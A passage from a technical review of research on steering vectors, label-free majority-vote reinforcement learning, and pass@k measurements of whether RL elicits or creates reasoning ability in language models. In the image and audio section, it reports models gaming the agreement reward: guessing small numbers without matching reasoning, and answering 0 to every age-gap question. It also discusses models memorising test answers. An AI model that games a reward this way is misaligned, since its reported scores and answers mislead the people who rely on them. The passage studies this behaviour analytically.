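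The training objective can matter more than the number of parameters. Liang, Cao and colleagues, in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a supervised method that is close to steering vectors. It multiplies each layer's output by one trained vector and adds another:

h′ = w ⊙ h + b

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Training this on 5,000 examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 87.3 to 82.9 percent. Qwen3-8B's MATH500 score fell from 82.0 to 54.2.

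Part of the damage came from how the solutions began. Liang and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of the fine-tuned model's solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and had the original model finish them. Qwen's accuracy was 43 percent, compared with 73 percent when the original model wrote the whole solution. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the last-layer vector improved the score largely by making a good opening word more likely.

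The added vector can also disturb how the model represents numbers. Researchers can estimate the number a model is processing from its hidden state h with a linear formula, N · h + d. Adding b to the hidden state shifts this estimate by N · b, whatever the number is. When Liang and colleagues pushed the hidden state along N while the model added four-digit numbers, it began to make mistakes such as 1234 + 4321 = 5560. Many of the trained vectors pushed the hidden state far enough along N to cause such errors, but errors involving numbers made up only 18 percent of the fine-tuned model's mistakes.

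They corrected the method by training on only the opening of each solution, applying the vectors only to the first tokens, and controlling the vectors' length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then reached 91.6 percent on GSM8K.

A reward for correct answers discourages this kind of damage, because a vector that causes arithmetic errors lowers the reward. Imitation training lacks this safeguard because it treats a digit in a calculation like any other token. The training examples may also contribute, since LoRA trained on the same data lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH500 score by 16.1 points, compared with 1.7 points for the vectors.

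### Using a tiny update to guarantee performance

Very small updates also make it possible to prove that a trained model will work on new problems. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee rests on the idea that an update with a short description cannot have memorised a large training set. In simplified form, with high probability,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C · ln 2 / 2m)

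where C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. The full version adds small terms for the randomness of sampling.

For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA, then distilled it into the 3,984-number adapter. They rounded each number to one of five values, which compressed the update to 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training problems, the penalty is √(5,355 / 912,570), or 7.7 percentage points. A million numbers stored at 2 bits each would raise the penalty to 123 points, making the guarantee worthless.

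When the same experiment was repeated for programming, general knowledge and database queries, the small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's score. This is strong evidence that the improvement did not come from memorising answers during reinforcement learning.

The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. It also assumes that the frozen model does not depend on the training problems. If the pretraining data included some of them, that assumption fails, and a short update could work partly by helping the model recall what it had seen.

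## Training the vectors without correct answers

The 2025 experiment rewarded solutions by checking them against a list of correct answers. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained the same 100,352 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, one vector per layer, but rewarded each solution for agreeing with the majority of the model's own solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.9 to 76.7 percent.

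### The training loop

The reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, who trained all of a model's weights on the questions of a test without using the answers. They called this test-time reinforcement learning. Vakada and colleagues kept the reward and trained only the vectors. For each problem:

1. The frozen model, with the current vectors added, writes 32 or 64 solutions.
2. A program reads the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the label.
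3. A solution earns +1 if its answer matches this label and −1 if it does not.
4. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages.
5. The update changes the vectors and leaves all the original weights alone.

After 200 updates the vectors stay fixed, and the model answers each problem once with greedy decoding. Using a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a mismatch makes no difference, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

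When every solution to a problem is wrong, correct labels would produce no update, but the loop still produces one because the vote rewards the most common wrong answer.

### How often the vote is right

Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. Vakada and colleagues call this the margin. If it is positive and the model samples N solutions independently from K possible answers, then

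P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) · e^(−NΔ²/2)

The bound comes from comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each solution scores +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least Δ, and the wrong answer can tie or win only if the average score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, shows that the chance of this is at most e^(−NΔ²/2). Adding this limit over the K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

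With five possible answers, the limits are:

| Margin | 32 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.3 | 95% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 0.13% |

For a margin of 0.3 and 64 solutions, the calculation gives 4 · e^(−2.88), or about 22 percent. The true error is usually far lower. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 44 percent and the four wrong ones 14 percent each, the chance of a failed vote is about 0.2 percent by a normal approximation. In a test on 64 MATH-500 problems, the vote was more accurate with more solutions and on problems where more of the solutions agreed.

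When the margin is negative, sampling more solutions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding lower bound on the error for problems with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ½ − γ, a vote among m solutions is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). For a model that is right 35 percent of the time, that is at least 53 percent with 17 solutions and about 95 percent with 65. The program cannot detect this case, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

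Zuo and colleagues suggest why training can work even when many labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote was correct on only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true labels would have given. Most solutions were wrong in different ways, so they matched neither the true answer nor the mistaken label and correctly received no reward.

That 92 percent is less reassuring than it sounds, because training can move the model toward a mistake even when most of the rewards are right. Suppose two of ten solutions give the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Seven of the ten rewards are right, but the update reinforces only the two solutions that share an error, and it penalizes the correct solution as much as the other seven.

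He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this process leads for a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, the best response to one round of rewards, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the current model, is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then to 0.83. Real updates are smaller, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence, its greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already gave.

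Long training with majority rewards can ruin a model. When He et al. trained on about 17,000 problems this way, accuracy at first matched that of training on correct labels, then fell while agreement among the solutions kept rising. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of up to 128 problems, but not on sets of 512 or more. MATH-500 is close to the larger size, so the 200-step limit in the steering runs may have helped them avoid collapse. Nobody has shown whether freezing the weights would prevent collapse in longer runs.

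### Labels and parameters compared

Vakada and colleagues trained four versions of each model on MATH-500 to separate the effect of the labels from that of the trainable parameters. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Trained parameters | Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Steering vectors | Majority vote | 76.67 | 79.50 |
| Steering vectors | Correct answers | 75.47 | 77.27 |
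| All weights | Majority vote | 77.00 | 83.80 |
| All weights | Correct answers | 87.93 | 85.13 |

Vectors trained without labels scored no lower than those trained with them. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with the vote scored 1.2 points higher, a difference about as large as the uncertainty from three runs. The 2.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is harder to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that the vote adds updates on problems where every solution is wrong, which may still teach the model to finish its solutions and box an answer.

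With full fine-tuning, training on correct answers instead of the majority vote raised the score by 10.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The share of full fine-tuning's gain that the vectors recover therefore depends heavily on the reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, they recovered 99 percent of the gain when both methods used the majority vote, but only 70 percent when both used correct answers.

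Vakada and colleagues suggest that the general model has more to gain from correct labels because its votes are noisier. Their results do not fit this well. Before training, a majority vote scored 73.4 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, and 65.5 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the general model started with more accurate voted labels. The math model could have overtaken it during training.

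Vectors trained with correct answers can still do better if they have more data. Vakada and colleagues also repeated the method of Sinii and colleagues with 40,000 labelled DeepScaleR problems. The resulting vectors scored 75.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 72.0 percent for a label-free set tested under identical conditions, even though only the label-free set had been trained on the test questions.

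The labelled and label-free vectors fixed many of the same problems. Of roughly 266 that the untrained model got wrong, the labelled vectors fixed 155 and the label-free ones 146. Both sets fixed 129 of these, compared with about 85 expected if they had fixed problems independently. Some overlap is natural, since any useful change will fix the easier problems first. The vectors were moderately similar in the earliest layers, with cosines of 0.22 to 0.33, and nearly orthogonal in the last, with a cosine of −0.035. In the logit lens, the labelled set's last vector pointed toward "To", while late label-free vectors pointed toward "solve", "Therefore" and the command that boxes an answer.

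Training the vectors took under 5 GPU-hours per run, compared with about 80 for full fine-tuning. Skipping the gradients for frozen weights explains only part of this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from communication between processors, because the full runs had to be split over four of them.

### Better reasoning or memorised answers

All four versions were trained on the same 500 problems later used to test them. The model that scored 87.93 percent had therefore been rewarded in training for the exact answers on its test.

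Reinforcement learning can make a model memorize such answers. If the model reaches the right number once by chance, the reward makes that number more likely the next time it sees the same question, even if the reasoning was poor. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) gives direct evidence from factual questions. Models' recall of false answers that training had reinforced rose by 4.83 percent on average, compared with 0.17 percent for those that received no training signal.

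Memorisation would produce the gap seen in Qwen2.5-7B between training with correct labels and training with majority labels. Memorising correct answers raises the test score, but memorising majority answers helps little on problems where the vote is wrong. Correct labels would also produce a gap if they made the model better at mathematics, because they reward the right solutions on those problems.

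Results from the math-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, don't settle whether full fine-tuning memorised the 500 answers. Labels helped it by only 1.3 points, and they should have helped more if the answers were easy to memorise. Zuo and colleagues likewise found that the two kinds of reward gave this model almost the same learning curve on MATH-500. But the general model ended up ahead of the specialised one only when it trained on the correct answers, which is odd if the labels were improving its mathematics.

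Vakada and colleagues tested the label-free vectors from MATH-500 on 4,500 held-out MATH problems without further training.

| Model | Without vectors | With vectors | Gain | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 70.9 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.5 | 75.4 | 22.9 | 23.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B kept 80 percent of its gain on the 4,500 new problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 97 percent, so most of what the vectors learned applies beyond the 500 questions. The same test on the fully fine-tuned models would help show why the labelled model leads the unlabelled one by 10.9 points. The lead should persist on the new problems if the labels improved the model's general skill, and disappear if the model mostly learned the answers.

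Researchers could support this check by changing the numbers in the problems, or by giving each model Wu and colleagues' truncated questions before and after training. *LaRA* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network by measuring how each layer's representations respond to problems that may have been in the reinforcement-learning data. It reports better detection than methods that use only the model's output.

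The 4,500 problems were new to the steering vectors but not necessarily to Qwen, whose pretraining data probably included much of MATH. The transfer result could therefore mean that the vectors improved Qwen's recall of both the training problems and these 4,500.

### LoRA with exactly as many parameters

Vakada and colleagues ran the same label-free procedure with a rank-1 LoRA that changed only the query projections in 14 layers. Each projection has 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, so the LoRA had 14 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 100,352 parameters. They also tested models that take images or audio, using AI2D (questions about diagrams), LogicVista (visual logic puzzles), MathVista (mathematics with pictures) and MMAU (questions about sound recordings).

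| Test | Untrained | Vote, no training | Equal-size LoRA | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| AI2D | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| LogicVista | 37.5 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| MathVista | 61.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| MMAU | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

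The vectors had the higher average on all six, although the difference on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is within the variation between runs. They also beat a rank-16 LoRA (5 million parameters) every time, and a rank-64 LoRA (20 million) on every test except AI2D.

The location of the change may explain much of the difference between the vectors and LoRA, so the comparison does not show that a constant shift is better than one that depends on the token. The equal-size LoRA changed only attention weights, and only in half the layers. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works much worse on attention weights alone than on the MLP, even with equal numbers of parameters, and saw the same in reinforcement learning on MATH. The larger LoRAs may also have changed only attention weights, since their parameter counts match adapters on the query and value projections of all 28 layers. The comparison does show that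 the number of parameters does not determine the result.

A second control comes closer to isolating the form of the update. It adds a change at the output of 14 layers, again with 100,352 parameters:

h′ = h + b · (a · h)

The strength of the direction b depends on the hidden state, as with the rank-1 gate described earlier. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version peaked at 73.9 percent, then fell to an average of 67.0 percent by the last step, and results varied widely between runs. It was similarly unstable in the other tests. Vakada and colleagues attribute the instability to the form of the update and the lack of a penalty for drifting. But they used the learning rate they had chosen for the constant vectors, and a lower rate might have kept this method stable.

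### Accessible gradient energy

To explain why equally small updates can differ so much, Vakada and colleagues measure how much of the full gradient each one can use. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward with respect to all the parameters, and P the operation that keeps only the part a restricted method can change. The accessible gradient energy is

E = ‖Pg‖²

Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 0.1). Training only the first gives an energy of 9, and training only the second gives 0.01. Either way, only one parameter is trained, but the slope is 30 times as steep for the first.

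If the slope of the expected reward does not change too abruptly, a step along Pg with a small enough step size η raises the expected reward by at least ηE/2. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. A steering vector has high energy when the gradients at many tokens point the same way, and low energy when they cancel.

Vakada and colleagues tested the idea on nine layers of the model, training one layer's vector of 3,584 numbers at a time. They measured each layer's energy on 16 problems, then ranked the layers by energy and by accuracy after training. The two rankings nearly matched, with a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.917, where 1 would mean an identical order. On average, a layer's position differed by about one place between the rankings.

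With only nine layers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.99. The theoretical bound applies to plain gradient steps, but the runs used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so removes most of the direct advantage of a large gradient. High energy may instead indicate layers where the gradient is consistent from batch to batch. The correlation is useful for choosing a layer before training, but it compares vectors only with one another, so it cannot explain why they beat LoRA.

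### Where the image and audio gains came from

A model can earn a reward for agreement without being right, so Vakada and colleagues checked what had changed in the image and audio tests. On AI2D, the official program failed much less often to find an answer in the model's output after training, which means part of the 4.7-point gain came from better formatting.

The audio gain is the weakest. Of MMAU's 1,000 questions, 153 use a single template, about how many words contain a certain stressed or unstressed sound. Accuracy on these rose from 40.5 to 55.6 percent, which accounts for 23 of the 35 additional correct answers. On the other 847 questions it rose by 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. In the solutions that Vakada and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning did not lead to the number it gave. In one, the model listed three words, counting a repeated word twice,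 and then answered "five". The model seems to have learned that smaller numbers are usually right.

MathVista has 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The untrained model mostly replied that it could not tell. The steered model answered 0 every time and was right once. Since all its solutions agreed, the reward did not penalize this behavior. It added only one correct answer to the score, but without labels to check against, the same problem could go unnoticed on a larger scale.

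The evidence for improvement is strongest on LogicVista. In the run that Vakada and colleagues examined, steering corrected 77 wrong answers and made 47 correct answers wrong, and they found no single type of question that accounted for the improvement.

### What this adds to the elicitation claim

The reward in these runs came entirely from the model's own answers, so training could not have added information from an answer key to the vectors. This is more direct evidence than the labelled experiment that the vectors elicit abilities the model already has.

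Before training, voting alone adds 27.5 points to Qwen2.5-7B's greedy score, or 89 percent of what the vectors add. The untrained model already gave the right answer more often than any other on nearly three-quarters of the problems, and the vectors mostly made that answer appear on the first attempt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting adds only 41 percent of what the vectors add. Some of the vectors' gain may come from better formatting, because a vote can succeed even if many solutions have no readable answer. Unreadable answers may also have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's greedy baseline of 45.9, since Zuo and colleagues measured 60.5 for the same model.

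Training without labels can raise a model's accuracy well above that of its initial majority vote. He et al. report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1 percent after label-free training of all its weights, compared with 50.8 percent for the untrained model's majority vote over 1,024 solutions. They label the test AIME 2024, but it was probably AMC, because the trained scores match those that Zuo et al. list for AMC. He et al. interpret the result as a real increase in ability. The result does show that training does more than copy the first majority. However, a correct answer can be among a model's samples without being the most common one, so the trained model could beat the vote without solving any problem that the base model never could.

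Training on some problems can also improve a model's performance on others. In a study by He and colleagues, a model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose after it was trained on 32 problems whose majority-vote labels were almost all wrong. The labels cannot have taught it to solve the test problems, so training must have strengthened some general habit, as with the random rewards described earlier.

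Two other methods improve scores without even a vote. In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) placed 20 vectors before the question and trained them only to make the model more certain of each next token. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0 to 74.4 percent on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.6 to 49.4. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) uses no reward. It takes a direction in weight space from the model before reinforcement learning, and moving the weights slightly along it makes solutions longer and adds up to 5.7 points on Qwen3-8B. The extra length was not enough by itself, since preventing a smaller model from ending its solution added repetitive text without improving accuracy.

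Majority rewards also helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500 when Zuo and colleagues trained all its weights. But the label-free steering experiments used only Qwen2.5 models, so it is unknown whether constant vectors would be enough for Llama.

The experiments are also not quite free of labels. Vakada and colleagues chose the learning rate, its schedule and the number of solutions separately for each task. If they compared the options by test accuracy, a little information from the correct answers influenced the training setup, though far too little to teach a model mathematics.

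This evidence doesn't rule out that label-free training can create an ability. A vote is more reliable than a single answer, so a model can learn from problems where the vote is right and improve on those where it was wrong, which makes the next round of votes more accurate. For the vectors, it is more pressing to test whether the vote matters at all. Training them with coin-flip rewards would show how much of the 30.8-point gain depends on agreement and how much comes from habits that almost any reward would strengthen in Qwen.

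## Two other tests of the elicitation claim: timed steering and repeated sampling

A constant vector stays on even where a habit such as checking a result does not help, so researchers have also tested the elicitation claim by using a trained model to determine when vectors are switched on and off in its base model. In another test, which uses no vectors, they sample many answers to each problem from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and compare which problems each version solves at least once.

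### Sorting reasoning into categories

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, October 2025) is the main study of timed steering. The figures below come from the revised ICML 2026 version. The study covers nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking model" derived from it. Four of the thinking models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied RLVR directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four others were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

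To find the categories, the group collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with a very small dictionary, usually 5 to 15 directions, and allowed at most three to be active in each sentence. Sentences that activate the same direction form a category. A language model read examples from each category and gave it a name, such as "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" or "Answer Declaration".

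The categories are fairly stable. When the group retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, 93 percent of the directions matched from run to run. The category names are less certain, because a person who independently labelled the same 15 categories agreed fully with the language model's names on eight and partly on six. The person's names tended to describe a subject where the model's described a mental operation.

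### Training the vectors and choosing the moment

The base model gets one vector for each category. Training works as follows.

1. The thinking model writes a solution, and the base model reads it.
2. A program finds the positions where the base model's most probable next token differs from the one the thinking model wrote.
3. At each such position, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's hidden state and picks the most active category, c.
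4. Gradient descent adjusts that category's vector so that the base model gives the thinking model's token a higher probability.

The steered hidden state is

h′ = h + α(h, c) · v(c)

where v(c) is the category's vector and α is a strength that a small network computes from the base model's hidden state h. The vector enters at a single layer, a little more than a third of the way through the model.

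The base and thinking models run side by side as a "hybrid" to solve each new problem. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid outputs it. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the thinking model's hidden state to select a category, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added. The table shows the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid recovered.

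| Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained, 0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| RL-trained, 1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| RL-trained, 7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| RL-trained, 32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| Distilled, Llama 8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
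| QwQ-32B (both) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The RL-trained models average 76 percent. The paper gives an average of 11 percent for distilled models, which matches its results only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average 8.5 percent.

The 32-billion-parameter models allow the cleanest comparison, because they share a base model and reach similar final scores. On MATH500, the hybrid built from the RL-trained model raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 61.1 to 81.8 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the RL-trained model. The hybrid built from the distilled model reached only 66.4 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation changes the abilities themselves.

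The difference could also come from how far each thinking model has moved from its base. Cai and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained constant vectors to imitate distant teachers. The average for the RL-trained models also masks a decline with model size. For the two larger models, the hybrid leaves 40 to 51 percent of the gap on the harder tests unexplained.

Prompting may also explain part of the gap. The base and hybrid models received only the question, while the thinking models were also told to reason step by step. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, slightly below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 71.5 percent, so the prompt probably held it back. A vector that only encourages a worked solution could recover that part of the gap. Giving the base model the same instruction would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

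### How much the thinking model contributes

The group ran four controls on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter RL-trained pairs, where the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Steering at the right moments with a randomly chosen category recovered 20 to 28 percent. Steering at random moments recovered 28 percent for the large model and nothing for the small one. The other two controls made both hybrids worse than their base models. One used random vectors of the same length, and the other randomised both the vectors and the categories and kept only the learned strengths.

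The directions, the categories and the moments therefore all matter, but the thinking model's activations determine the categories and the moments. To produce those activations, the thinking model processes the whole solution so far with all its trained weights. The hybrid shows that a base model can carry out many steps of a solution once a trained model has pointed to them, but not that the base model could solve the problem with the vectors alone.

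Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too sparse to pass on the answers, but a rough calculation suggests that sparsity alone cannot establish this. If the program steers 60 of 1,000 tokens and chooses among ten categories each time, the choice of positions can carry up to about 327 bits and the choice of categories another 199. A whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only 10 bits.

The vectors are too crude to use most of that capacity, but they could help correct individual tokens. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the disagreement marks the mistake, and even a small push may move the model to its second choice. About half of the steered positions for the 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model on MATH500 fell into two calculation categories, so such corrections may be common. The random-category control suggests that steering at the marked positions in some learned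 direction closes about a quarter of the gap. A sharper control would use no vectors and let the base model write its second most probable token at every disagreement. Another would train a classifier on the base model's own activations to choose when to steer.

Steering can produce large gains without timing from outside. The constant vectors of Sinii and colleagues nearly matched full fine-tuning on most models, with no trained model running alongside. The base model's later layers may already supply some of the timing.

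### A backtracking direction in a base model

A base model can also contain an ingredient of a behaviour it cannot produce. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of that model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They had GPT-4o mini mark where the distilled model backtracked in 300 solutions. They then computed a steering vector as a difference of average layer 10 activations, using the window 8 to 13 tokens before each of those points. They repeated this with the base model's activations on the same text, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

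The vector from the base model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The logit lens supports this conclusion by showing that the base model's vector does not point toward "wait" or "but", so its effect is not just to promote those words.

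The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the distilled model's ordinary text and does not reliably predict backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. The result concerns one distilled model, so it provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. It fits the hybrid results for the same pair of Llama models, where steering the base model recovered essentially none of the gap.

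### What pass@k measures

Steering experiments look for a trained model's abilities inside its base model. Repeated sampling looks for them in the base model's answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each 2 percent of the time, while the tuned model solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other.

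| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better when only one answer is sampled, but the base model can solve more problems with repeated sampling, so both results are needed to describe what training did.

In practice researchers don't know p. They sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and use

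pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent, because half of the possible pairs include the correct answer.

### The evidence that the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their RL-trained versions, using the same prompt and no worked examples. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

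The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
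| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |

After 150 steps, GRPO had more than doubled pass@1 on Omni-MATH but barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. RLOO, the method used in the steering experiments, nearly tripled pass@1 without changing pass@256.

These figures are milder than the paper's summary, which says that base models do better at large k on every benchmark. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. On this evidence, a few hundred steps of RLVR change a model's coverage little at first and may narrow it later. Both findings are consistent with the elicitation claim, which requires only that training adds few new solutions.

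Comparing which problems each model solved supports the elicitation claim more directly. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed. Guessing cannot explain the programming result, because a program has to pass a set of tests. By contrast, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than its base model at every k.

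The group also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. The base model assigned them high probabilities, comparable to those of its own more typical answers, but the check covered only two problems.

### Counting only correct reasoning

A model given 1,024 attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by luck or through faulty steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, is named after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

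They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, which the base model cannot have memorised. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

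Yue and colleagues print two solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to hard AIME problems as evidence that the base model can reason correctly, and one of them shows why the distinction matters. In it, the model gets a negative number of residents, rejects it as impossible and starts again, so this base model can evidently backtrack. But it also adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 for a sum that should be 905. These two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

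Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let sound and faulty reasoning reach the right answer with probabilities A and B. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − q)(A − B)

faulty reasoning: −q(A − B)

With q = 0.2, A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, these are +0.64 and −0.16, so training favors sound reasoning even though the program checks only answers. If q is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes how training makes existing sound reasoning more common, which is consistent with the elicitation claim. The real challenge to the claim is the persistent gap on AIME, where the base model produced no acceptable solutions to some problems even in 1,024 attempts.

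That challenge depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The group had it check each solution several times, tried three rules for combining its verdicts, and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge could still be biased toward the explicit style of RL-trained models and reject base-model solutions that skip steps. When Yue and colleagues checked solutions to difficult AIME problems by hand, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to settle the matter, but human graders who don't know which model wrote each solution could settle it.

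### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps, and performance kept improving, according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues criticise other studies for stopping after a few hundred steps, before a model can explore new ways of reasoning. It treats shrinking and expanding coverage as two stages of training.

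Accounts of the *ProRL* result differ. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) says *ProRL* claims that the trained model stays ahead of its base, whereas Wen and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Training for more steps is not enough by itself, since Yue and colleagues' model lost coverage during their GRPO run. Sampling more rollouts per problem may help. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose, although the base model still scored higher in the end.

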